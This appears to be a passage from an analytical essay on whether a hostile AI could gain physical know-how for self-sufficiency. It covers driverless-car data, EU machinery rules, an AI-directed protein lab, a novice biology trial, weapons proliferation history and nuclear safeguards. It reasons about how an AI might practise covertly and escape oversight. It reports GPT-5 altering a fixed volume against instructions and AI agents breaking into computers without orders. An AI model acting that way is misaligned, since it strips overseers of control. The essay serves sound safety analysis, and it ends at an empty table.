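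All of this evidence measures harm and reflects skill only indirectly, since a car can also avoid crashes by driving slowly or refusing difficult routes. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and The Verge noted that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data.

For years California came closer to measuring skill than crash reports do, by making companies count how often a test driver took over or the system gave up. But companies differed on what they thought worth counting, and the rule covered testing but not paid service. The best public measure would probably combine how often a car asks staff for help with how many miles people had to drive in a new city before the car could drive there alone. Waymo must know both numbers, but the crash reports include neither.

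Regulators can move quickly when they see harm. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. An improvement in ability would not have prompted a similar response. When Waymo's cars became good enough for the company to launch in a new city in nine months, the authorities and most of the public had no reason to object.

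There are far fewer records on factory robots than on driverless cars. American employers must report deaths and serious injuries at work, whatever machine was involved, but nobody needs a permit to let a robot arm practise a new task, and no agency publishes how many hours such arms have worked. The arms can also practise much more freely, because a failed fold wastes a few seconds, while a failed turn on the road can kill someone. A hostile AI would need the skills of factory robots more than the ability to drive.

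### European rules for machines that keep learning

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will set stricter requirements for factory machines from 20 January 2027. It does not cover cars, which have their own approval rules. It also excludes machines specially built for military or police use, and research machines built for temporary use in laboratories. If governments built robot factories out of military fear, as in *AI 2027*, some of the machines could fall outside the regulation.

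For machines with what the text calls "self-evolving behaviour", manufacturers must design the controls so that:

- the machine does nothing beyond its defined task and space;
- people can correct it at any time to keep it safe;
- it records data on its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year;
- neither the machine nor its operators can change its settings, even while it is learning, if the change could be dangerous.

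Manufacturers must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess certain high-risk products, including safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

It is unclear which machines count as self-evolving. The standards blog Cristal Standards (2025) points out that most AI models are fixed once the customer has them. It interprets the regulation as concerned with what a system can do as well as when it learns, so fixed models could count too. This matters for a robot like Ultra's, which learns nothing by itself in the warehouse but improves with every update.

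The rule about updates leaves room for regular retraining, because retraining is planned. A "substantial modification", which can oblige a firm to treat the machine as a new product, is one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that makes the machine more dangerous. A model that grips parcels better may also not count as safety software, in which case the five-year log would not record its installation.

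The EU's AI Act, a broader law from 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Their makers must keep logs, monitor performance, report serious incidents, and guard against a system's own errors distorting its later training. A change does not require a new assessment if the maker planned and documented it at the first one.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also stopped those duties from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that the regulation's own start date did not change. The 2023 rules on learning machines will therefore apply for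 about 18 months without the fuller AI requirements. Industry groups had asked for at least two more years before outside assessments of AI became compulsory, and the European trade union confederation, ETUC, opposed the request.

A European inspector who suspected a factory robot was unsafe could use these records to find out which safety software it ran and how it had made a particular decision. But the manufacturer keeps the records, and an authority can see them only after a reasoned request, and only to check that the machine meets the safety rules. The inspector would not learn how many tasks the robot had learned since delivery, whether its recordings had trained a model for another machine, or who else could run that model.

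The Commission still has to write the requirements for 2028, which must reflect the AI Act's duty to monitor products after sale. It could require manufacturers to declare when they put a model trained on one kind of work into a machine that does another. Inspectors could then trace a skill from one workplace to the next, even if no machine had hurt anyone.

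## Laboratories directed by AI: OpenAI and Ginkgo

Skill in a laboratory tends to be spread out rather than held in one machine, which makes it harder for an inspector to trace. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 had directed Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston for six months, and that the work had made one method of producing proteins 40% cheaper. GPT-5 sent out designs for experiments and received files of numbers, but never physically handled anything.

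The method, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins outside living cells. Technicians break open bacteria, extract the machinery that makes proteins, and mix it with DNA encoding the protein they want, salts, sugars and other chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so researchers find good mixtures largely by trying them.

### Who proposed, who ran and who checked

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe six rounds of the same loop:

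1. GPT-5 designed plates of tiny wells, with 78 different mixtures on each plate and four copies of every mixture.
2. A program rejected designs that the machines could not carry out. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check.
3. Robot arms moved the plates between dispensers, incubators and a reader that measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well had made more of it.
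4. Software converted the readings into yields and returned them to GPT-5, which interpreted them, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next plates.

The six rounds tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, and the whole project tested about 36,000. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design faults. On one, GPT-5 had made room for other ingredients by changing a volume it was supposed to leave alone, and staff discovered this only after the robots had run the plate.

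People did a lot of the work. Ginkgo staff wrote every protocol the robots followed. Eight people prepared batches of the bacterial extract, eight loaded and unloaded materials, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. In the first round, GPT-5 wrote in its notebook that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields. Staff tested the ingredients by hand, diluted some so that the machines could dispense them accurately, and replaced others that were forming solids. The typical variation on a plate fell to 17%, from more than 40% on some early plates. GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 new ingredients. Staff bought those that were commercially available, but most of the enzymes were not, so they left those out.

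OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that laboratory work "still involves practical details that need experienced operators". All the researchers who wrote the paper are current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo. The two companies also paid for the work, and the paper reports no replication by an outside laboratory.

### How much of the saving came from the model

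The team measured success by the cost of the mixture per gram of protein it made. The best earlier recipe, published by another group in 2025, cost $1,676 a litre and made 2.4 grams, or $698 a gram. The best new recipe cost $422 a gram and made 3.04 grams a litre, which works out at about $1,283 a litre. So the new mixture was 23% cheaper per litre and yielded 27% more protein.

Most of the $393 saved per litre came from using less bacterial extract and less DNA, the two most expensive ingredients; all the other chemicals account for only about $64. But in the procedure Smith and colleagues describe, the robots normally put the same amounts of extract and DNA in every well, so people may have chosen those amounts.

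The higher yield is harder to attribute. Between the third and fourth rounds, staff improved the extract and switched to a different DNA construct. They also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper with the earlier recipe. Results then jumped, and Smith and colleagues credit the jump to all the changes together. GPT-5 had suggested several of that paper's important ingredients before seeing it, so it did more than copy. The team also took the earlier recipe's performance from the other group's publication instead of running both recipes side by side.

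Staff tested the most promising mixtures by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. The same recipe made less than a tenth as much in the robots' plates (0.29 grams a litre), probably because it got less oxygen.

### Where the learning stayed

The recipe is public, so any later AI that trains on scientific papers can learn it. The recipe works for only some other proteins. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve more, the mixture produced easily visible amounts of six, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

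The two companies hold the experimental records, almost 150,000 data points. During the experiment GPT-5 had results in its context, the material a model can draw on while it works on a request. A model loses its context when the session ends unless someone supplies the material again. Training on the results could store lessons from them in the model's weights, which last longer, but Smith and colleagues do not describe any retraining. They do say that the laboratory produced data "at a scale sufficient to support reinforcement learning". OpenAI both developed the model and partnered in the experiment, so it would not face the obstacle that an AI company would face at TSMC, where the factory's owner guards the data. Whether a model retains those lessons depends mostly on whether OpenAI thinks the training worthwhile.

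Staff recorded some lessons in software and text, so no AI had to learn them. After GPT-5 altered the fixed volume, they added a rule to the checking program that will constrain any later model using the program. They also learned which solutions the dispensers handled badly and described much of this in the paper's supplement. This written physical know-how could help a reader avoid the same problems, but the reader would still have to learn to make a good batch of extract.

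If OpenAI did train a model on all of this, the model would probably get better at planning thousands of tests and interpreting noisy results. That could also help in a chip factory, where engineers hunt for the causes of defects in a similar way.

### Why a robot laboratory may replace hand skill

A student learning to pipette has to get used to how hard to press and how fast to let go. One of Ginkgo's machines moves tiny droplets with sound waves, without touching the liquid, so neither a human nor an AI practises pipetting by using it. The machine's design removes the need for that skill, as long as the liquids suit the machine and somebody maintains it.

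In Collins's terms, the laboratory avoids the need for somatic knowledge instead of passing it to a new learner. An AI that directed such a laboratory for years might learn nothing about handling liquids that it could use elsewhere, which favours the delay argument. But an AI that could command the machines wouldn't need the skill, whether or not anyone had retained it. The delay would then depend on how many tasks such machines can do and who controls them.

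Laboratories directed by AI can do fewer tasks than the word "autonomous" implies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, distinguishes laboratories that are well integrated but can do only a narrow range of physical tasks from ones that are dexterous but hard to connect to an AI. Ginkgo's is closer to the first kind. Its robots work with standard plates, and people fix leaking pumps and jammed doors.

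A laboratory robot can also learn manual skills through practice. *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) connected a language model to a robot arm, a camera, a scale and a water-quality meter. The arm practised pouring 20 grams of water over 40 trials, and the system recorded which wrist speeds and stopping points worked. Its average error fell to 0.083 grams, compared with 0.133 for a hand-tuned controller, and it poured in 11 seconds instead of 20. The system then adjusted its settings for sugar solution and olive oil without human retuning. In tests on different liquids and amounts, 41 of 43 pours were within 0.2 grams of the target.

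Wang and colleagues' system keeps what it learns as notes in a memory bank and looks up the relevant ones before each task, while the model's weights stay fixed. A robot can therefore retain a skill without the retraining that Physical Intelligence's arms need. A developer could presumably give the notes to a successor model. People could also read or delete them, which is much harder with a skill stored in weights. The system's scope is still small because people designed the basic actions that the arm combines. Wang and colleagues expect this to limit how well it handles unfamiliar operations.

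### Larger laboratories and fewer people

AI had run laboratory equipment before GPT-5 did. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for a common way to connect AI agents to instruments, lists several examples. A wheeled robot in Liverpool did about 700 chemistry experiments in eight days, and the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days of unattended operation. Each system did one kind of work, and much of the progress in 2026 was that AI could do a wider range of tasks and more of the setup.

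Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols because they wanted GPT-5 to concentrate on the biology, but AI may take over that work too. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) built an AI agent that writes such protocols from a scientist's plain-language request, described in *From Prompts to Protocols*. It succeeded on the first attempt 97% of the time, but the tests took place in three simulated laboratories, where solutions can't clog nozzles.

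In November 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA in Nature. It is a laboratory where someone types one request and several AI agents plan the DNA experiments and carry them out. According to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), it can operate more than 20 types of equipment, and one project may take thousands of operations. In one test its yields matched those of experts. Haibo Chen, one of the researchers, said that in many existing systems human experts still have to configure the instruments, which is part of what Ginkgo's staff did for GPT-5. People still do the physical jobs of restocking AutoDNA's chemicals and servicing its machines, and Playtech's *Inteligența artificială conduce singură un laborator din China* adds general supervision. The title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students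 fix them from bed* (2026) describes a similar division of labour elsewhere.

Ginkgo's laboratory has grown as well. In October 2026 Araceli Biosciences and Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced that the laboratory had more than 100 robot carts and that dozens of scientists used it every day, sending in protocols and getting data the next day. Ginkgo is also giving remote access to research teams in a $1.5 billion American government programme, and expects to supply equipment for similar laboratories at three universities.

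For the opportunity step, remote access matters more than the number of carts. If a customer lets an AI agent write its orders, the laboratory receives the same kind of file a scientist would send. An AI could gain long experience directing experiments through many customers without anyone finding the orders odd. Cotra's route to self-sufficiency, which relies on AI-directed laboratory work and does not need humanoid robots, would start in much this way. But a central laboratory records every order and can refuse one, and an AI that turned on people would lose the staff who make the extract and fill the machines.

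### Can AI lend its knowledge to a novice's hands?

Where no robot is available, an AI could direct people instead. Shulman and Lee both expect this to work well before robots replace workers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test, a randomised trial run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

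They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. They received training only in safety and, before the assignment, in how to use a chatbot. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, which included growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA.

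Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show whether AI helped or hurt. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they didn't finish.

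The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core sequence, nearly three times the actual share. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

In the internet group, 55% learned to keep human cells alive and growing, compared with 69% of the AI group. Experts had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but these novices had only the internet and unlimited attempts. Collins's laser builders couldn't succeed from written sources, but these participants could watch videos, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Some tacit knowledge that people think takes an apprenticeship may need only a few weeks of practice and a good demonstration, which is a bigger problem for the delay argument than anything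 the chatbots did.

The result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The AI group struggled with the DNA task partly because the models gave them wrong sequences and materials, and better models could correct such errors of knowledge without any feel for bench work. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that already make fewer of these errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the models of mid-2025 had also outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet they did not help novices much. High test scores in 2026 therefore can't show whether newer models would help novices more, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with them.

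The trial also didn't test the kind of coaching Shulman and Lee have in mind, in which an AI watches continuously and speaks up when someone makes a manual error. Participants had to stop and ask for help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality might convey demonstrations better than text does.

### What scientists think AI lacks

Working scientists have their own reasons to keep AI away from the bench. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 hands-on researchers, mostly in their workplaces, in fields from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. Several seem to share a laboratory. All of them knew of AI tools but used them mainly for programming, planning and writing.

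They gave three kinds of reason. First, mistakes would do too much damage. One neuroscientist may spend eight hours or more operating on a rat that he has trained for months. Second, some settings make AI impractical, such as a fusion laboratory that bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks to prevent contamination. Third, they doubted that AI could match their tacit knowledge and judgement. A student who tests robots in deserts and on volcanoes found that ChatGPT couldn't help with a mechanical fault because she couldn't put the robot's movement into words. A neuroengineer's workplace considered automating the placement of tiny, fragile tissue samples under a microscope but decided that a person was more reliable. He said that a person who drops a pipette knows at once what else has become dirty, and that some tasks happen only once, so training a machine for them isn't worth the effort.

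These are the opinions of a small group, weighted towards people early in their careers, and most of them had chatbots in mind. The opinions are better evidence of why AI is rarely used at the bench than of what it could learn there. The neuroengineer's point about one-off tasks is the most likely to last, because it would apply even to a capable robot. It also matters for a self-sufficient AI, whose repairs would often be one-off tasks.

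### Cameras at the bench

The same scientists would welcome some of the recording that an AI would need. Nearly all complained that know-how disappears when people leave or forget. They described shelves of binders that nobody reads and habits that new colleagues can learn only from a mentor. When Hou and colleagues asked them to sketch an ideal assistant, one imagined a mounted camera that would watch his experiments and correct him as he worked. A biochemist wanted AI to note her mistakes and warn the next person who reached the same step.

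Such a system would collect what Reed says is missing, a record of people doing the work instead of describing it. It would also record their errors and how they fixed them, which published methods usually leave out. So far it is mostly an idea. Robot companies such as Generalist already record people handling objects, but published projects that record scientists' skills this way are hard to find.

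Hou and colleagues doubt that video would be enough. A fusion scientist can tell by feel whether a fuel capsule is sitting correctly in a handheld tool, and a camera can't record that feel. Brooks makes the same objection to training robots on video. Some of the most delicate work happens in rooms that ban electronic devices, so it wouldn't be recorded at all.

Retention would depend largely on where the footage went. A university laboratory might keep it on its own server, where it would help only later students. If the assistant came from one of the large AI companies, the footage could reach the developer of a general model, depending on the contract. Laboratories would probably negotiate over this, as TSMC would, but their aim would be to protect unpublished results. Few would think to ask what manual skills the developer's next model might learn from the footage.

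## Weapons know-how gained in civilian work: what history shows

Nobody has yet seen an AI carry skills from approved work into hostile use, but people have tried to turn civilian training into weapons, and scholars have studied several of these attempts closely. These cases are only an analogy for AI, because people forget, retire and cannot copy themselves. But they are the best available evidence on whether skills learned lawfully transfer to hostile use, and whether anyone notices.

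### Khan's job in the Netherlands

Urenco, a company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, enriches uranium for nuclear power stations and has a Dutch plant in Almelo. The same process can make material for bombs. In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium, joined FDO, a laboratory that did research for the Almelo plant. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* describes his security check as a questionnaire, on which he claimed that he would soon become a Dutch citizen. He got into the plant itself in 1974.

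In 2005 the Dutch radio programme Argos reported that Khan had taken home technology much more advanced than the public knew. The government had kept this from parliament since 1979, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch archive on nuclear power. Members of parliament received a report on the affair in February 1980, but officials had cut the part about the newer technology, according to the same archive's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*.

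Khan took the job two years before India's first nuclear test, which prompted Pakistan to start its own enrichment project. He may therefore have learned the trade honestly and only later decided to use it for weapons. That would match the version of the patience step that doesn't require anyone to keep up a plot for years.

### Who noticed, and what they did

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, became suspicious while Khan was still there. According to *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a Dutch Ministry of the Interior memo on whether the state had harmed Veerman, Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph drawings of enrichment machines at Khan's home. That year Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously to report a foreign colleague, but saw no result. In 1976 he told his manager he was surprised that this colleague could see information that he himself had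 needed a security screening to see. He kept it vague because he knew the manager and Khan got on well.

Khan left in December 1975 and did not come back. In September 1976 the parent company's directors finally invited Veerman to a meeting, where he detailed his suspicions with an officer of the Dutch security service present. The following year Khan wrote to ask him for photographs of state secrets, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. He later told the security service he had heard that it would be better to burn the letter, because it could endanger the firm if the police got it. FDO then applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority eventually found it likely that his reports had contributed to his dismissal.

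Official action came later still. British members of parliament asked about Khan and about security at Almelo in June 1979 (Hansard, 1979), and a Dutch government working group completed its inquiry that October. An Amsterdam court gave its verdict in November 1983. According to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, Khan did not attend his trial.

The Dutch government may have known much sooner that Khan was stealing secrets. Ruud Lubbers, economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said on Dutch radio in 2005 that he had learned of the thefts in 1975. By his account, reported in Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, the CIA asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) adds that the Dutch held off again in 1986. Lubbers was speaking thirty years after the event, and sources differ somewhat on the dates. Kernenergie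 in Nederland puts the second occasion in 1985, and Stop Wapenhandel cites a New York Times report that places the first in the late 1970s.

If Lubbers was right, officials recognised the theft and chose to watch. This weakens the delay argument more than a failure to notice would, because the argument depends on people acting when they see a danger. A request that had no place in Khan's job worried Veerman, but Khan's growing command of his trade did not, so a more careful learner who asked for nothing unusual might have alarmed nobody.

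### What Pakistan still had to do

Pakistan founded its enrichment laboratory in July 1976, seven months after Khan left FDO. Its prime minister announced in 1997 that the country had nuclear weapons, and it tested them the following year, but historians generally think it could have built a weapon by the mid-1980s. By that estimate, Pakistan needed roughly ten more years after Khan had spent about three and a half years in a lawful job.

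Much of that time went on things that no employee can carry home. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, Michael Aaron Dennis gives a partial list of what a country needs to make nuclear weapons. It includes physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. Khan also still lacked information in 1977, or he would not have written to Veerman. He needed parts as well. FDO's former lawyer recalled that the criminal investigation of the firm concerned components it had sent to Pakistan at Khan's request.

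Nobody can say how long Pakistan would have taken without Khan, so the case doesn't show how much time his job saved. It does show that gaining the skill and building the machines and organisation are separate delays, which the delay argument tends to merge. A lawful job supplied a good part of the skill, but the machines and organisation still took about a decade. People had that decade to respond, and by its end Pakistan could build a bomb. Khan also ran a secret network that sold nuclear know-how to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

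### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious cult that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to develop biological weapons. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Philipp Bleek of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies regards this programme as the most extensive that any non-state group had run. Several members had university training in science, and the cult had money and a permanent base, but it never produced a working biological weapon.

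Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, explains the failure by looking at how groups hold skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that expertise and information do not guarantee success, because a programme also depends on how its leaders organise the work and manage people, and on the social setting in which the scientists cooperate. In her 2014 book of the same title, she compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum's. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) review the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, and the author replies.

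On this account, the knowledge that matters is local and depends partly on the relations between people. Aum lost tacit knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security, although its members and their books presumably moved too. The American and Soviet programmes had long delays and repeated failures when they transferred work between sites. Even scientists trained in one branch of biology find it hard to apply their expertise in another. George Mason University (2024), introducing a podcast with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, makes the strong claim that even a full understanding of civilian uses of biological agents does not easily become weapons expertise.

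In the trial by Hong and colleagues, many novices learned without a mentor to keep cells alive, which suggests that single bench skills can spread more easily than this. But a programme has to combine many such skills, and the participants mostly failed at the longer sequence.

Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, complains that the book never says clearly what would count as success, so readers can't tell how high the barriers are. He points to an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility in 1979, which he says could have killed tens of thousands had the wind been different. By the book's account, the Soviet weapon wasn't ready for large-scale testing until years later. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an accident isn't a weapon, which she defines as something that can cause mass casualties when delivered. Hymans has a point, because a military wants reliable weapons that spare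 its own troops, and an attacker without those requirements could stop at a lower standard. The hostile AI in the earlier discussion of driverless trucks was in a similar position.

Khan and Aum differed in at least two ways, and either could explain the different outcomes. Khan's skills transferred well, but he moved between two very similar enrichment projects and had the backing of a government that wanted the result. Aum's members had general scientific training, and they took on an unfamiliar task in secret with only a cult to support them.

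For an AI, running a power station for itself would be nearly the same work as running one for customers. Most of the skills an AI needs to be self-sufficient would carry over in this way, so Aum's failure is weak evidence about them. It is more relevant to the other half of a takeover, overcoming people. An AI with years of experience in chip factories might be as poorly prepared for that as Aum's scientists were for weapons work.

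### Secrecy slows learning

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy makes a weapons programme worse at science, because secret programmes pick staff for loyalty, keep teams apart and discourage people from sharing mistakes. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons in secret for about twenty years after it signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. Despite spending heavily and employing many people, it did not produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents. Political interference and a rigid economy also held the programme back.

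This finding supports the reply to the delay argument. An AI that learns in approved work doesn't have to hide its practice while the approval lasts, and it has colleagues, feedback and a stable place to practise. But it would have to learn in secret whatever the approved work leaves out, and learning is slowest in secret. In the earlier invented example, about 5 of the 18 months of practice remained, which would take 10 months if secrecy halved the pace.

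This history also suggests that rules can be useful even when nobody can fully enforce them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and many analysts think it merely drove programmes underground. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the treaty still slowed them, because underground programmes perform badly. If governments forbade AI systems to practise certain tasks, such as running a whole industrial site with no people, an AI that wanted the practice would have to get it covertly. The rule would work only if it covered tasks that customers don't need, because firms would otherwise press for exemptions.

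Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, asks whether it might be better to let hostile groups waste their effort on weapons they can't build. Their attempts would also reveal their intentions. He recalls that in the late 1970s American officials let Iran import lasers for enriching uranium because they thought the method wouldn't work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees. She argues that leaving a programme alone gives it the continuity it needs to succeed, and that outsiders are bad at judging what it can achieve. The CIA's reported handling of Khan supports her view, since watching him may have produced good intelligence but did not stop Pakistan's bomb or his later sales.

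### Skill that fades when nobody uses it

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi looked at the opposite problem, in which a country has the skill and lets it lapse. Their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb. Textbook physics would survive, but anyone who wanted the weapon again would have to go through something like the original process of invention.

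The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises the evidence. Physicists at first expected the design work at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first bombs, to be easy, but it ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the American project. Iraq bought much of its equipment but needed time to learn how to operate it. When it lost the Gulf War, it had still not solved all the problems of producing the material for a weapon and designing one.

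These durations overstate the delay caused by missing skill because they include the time needed to produce the material, which was a huge effort in a country devastated by the war. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude device fairly quickly.

Tacit knowledge was already being lost when they wrote. Weapons designers told them that computer programs of up to a million lines had not removed the need for human judgement, and that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book gives the example of the early 2000s, when the country had trouble producing a material for its Trident missile warheads because specialists had retired. Nick Ritchie builds on the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), where he treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of the things that would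 make disarmament hard to reverse.

Industrial skill could fade in the same way once machines take over the practice, as Alt and colleagues warned. If an AI ran a power grid well for twenty years, the engineers who remembered how to run it by hand would retire. A late warning would then be less useful than an early one that gave the same time to respond, because people would have to spend part of that time relearning the work. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* discusses where a new nuclear state would find its trained workers, and a society that wanted to take its factories back from machines would face much the same problem.

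### Breakout time and how inspectors use it

In nuclear policy, breakout time is the estimated time a state with a lawful nuclear industry would need to make enough material for one bomb if it decided to. Turning that material into a weapon would take more time. The estimate assumes the state already knows how to run its plants, so it depends on machines and stocks of nuclear material and doesn't measure skill.

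A state can shorten its breakout time without breaking any rule by building more capacity to make fuel for its power stations. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps this visible through checks called safeguards. The state declares its plants and nuclear material, and inspectors visit, measure what is there and compare it with the state's records. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If material is missing, or a plant is doing something the state did not declare, the inspectors have reason to ask questions. They can learn from ordinary work because they have a declared normal pattern to compare it with.

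Suppose, with invented figures, that a state's breakout time is 12 months, that inspectors visit every month, and that they need another month to be sure of a finding. Other governments then have at least 10 months to respond. If the state lawfully doubles its capacity, its breakout time falls to about 6 months and the time to respond falls to about 4. Governments can see this change coming and object before the state has broken a promise. According to the reply to the delay argument, this kind of early warning will be missing for AI.

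Two gaps in nuclear safeguards matter for the comparison with AI. Safeguards track material, but Khan took knowledge, so an inspector who checked the accounts at Almelo would have found no material missing. Safeguards also work best at declared sites, and Pakistan built its own plant in secret.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that biology has no equivalent of the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mine to reactor along which inspectors can place checks. Nearly every microbe, instrument and process that a weapons programme uses also has a medical or scientific purpose. She thinks inspections under the chemical weapons treaty are a better model for biology, because inspectors routinely visit an industry whose products have many civilian uses.

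An AI's physical know-how falls somewhere between these cases. Some of what inspectors count has a rough counterpart.

| What nuclear inspectors check | Possible counterpart for AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declared plants | Workplaces where an AI directs machines or workers | There could be far too many to visit |
| Stocks of material | Hours of recorded practice, task by task | Copying a record leaves nothing missing |
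| Number and type of enrichment machines | Robots and computers that could run the model | A software update can give them new work |
| Transfers between plants | Models trained in one workplace and used in another | Often only the developer knows |

The second row shows the most serious problem. Material accounting works because uranium can't be copied, so what went in, minus what came out, should still be there. But a thief who copies the skill in a robot company's model leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. Only robots, chips and power stations can be accounted for like uranium, and counting them shows how long a lack of machines would delay a hostile AI, but not how long a lack of skill would.

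A more direct test would measure how long a plant could run without its staff. A regulator could have the workers step back for a day, then for a week, and record each time somebody had to intervene. This time would be more informative than a count of practice hours, and an increase would be hard to mistake for ordinary business. But the test would also give the AI practice at running the plant alone, which customers have little reason to pay for. Inspectors could prevent the AI from learning from the test by keeping the records out of the developer's training data, at least if the AI had no other way to remember.

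### Where AI differs from the people in these cases

Khan could work in only one country at a time, and he had to explain things to colleagues who hadn't been to Almelo. If a developer trains a model on records from one factory, every copy of that model has the skill from the start. The Soviet and British copying efforts took years because skill moved slowly between people, so they are a poor guide to how long one AI would need to teach another. They are still a fair guide to how long an AI might take to learn the skill from documents alone.

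A stored model also keeps its skills, whereas the few dozen weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi describe could be gone within a generation. Those skills can still go out of date, since one tuned to a particular gripper may be of little use once nobody makes that gripper. A developer can delete a model and its records in an afternoon if it can find all the copies, but no government can erase the knowledge of a generation of engineers that quickly.

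The finding about teams suggests that an AI might not be able to use everything it learned in sanctioned work. Lynn Eden, who introduces the roundtable, describes research by Linda Argote and Paul Ingram, according to which an organisation's knowledge sits in the links between its members, their tasks and their tools, and transfers successfully only if those links fit the new setting. An AI that works beside people in a factory learns its own part and some of theirs. If the people then disappear, the links that ran through them disappear too. The AI would be in Aum's position after the move to Mount Fuji, keeping much of its knowledge but lacking the arrangement that made it work.

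A group of AI copies might rebuild the arrangement faster than people could. It would have no rivalry between military services and no staff chosen for party loyalty, two of the faults that crippled the programmes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied. But identical copies may share blind spots, and so miss mistakes that people from different trades can catch in one another's work. None of the historical programmes had a workforce of AI copies, so they give no basis for estimating how long the copies would take to learn to work together.

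## How soon people noticed unauthorized acts by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of copies of an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by using software tools, worked together on a break-in that nobody had ordered. Several companies' agents got into strangers' computers that year, mostly during tests. These incidents are a guide to how patient today's systems are and how soon people notice when something goes wrong, but not to how an AI might learn to run a factory, because they were digital.

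| Act | Discovery | Disclosure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
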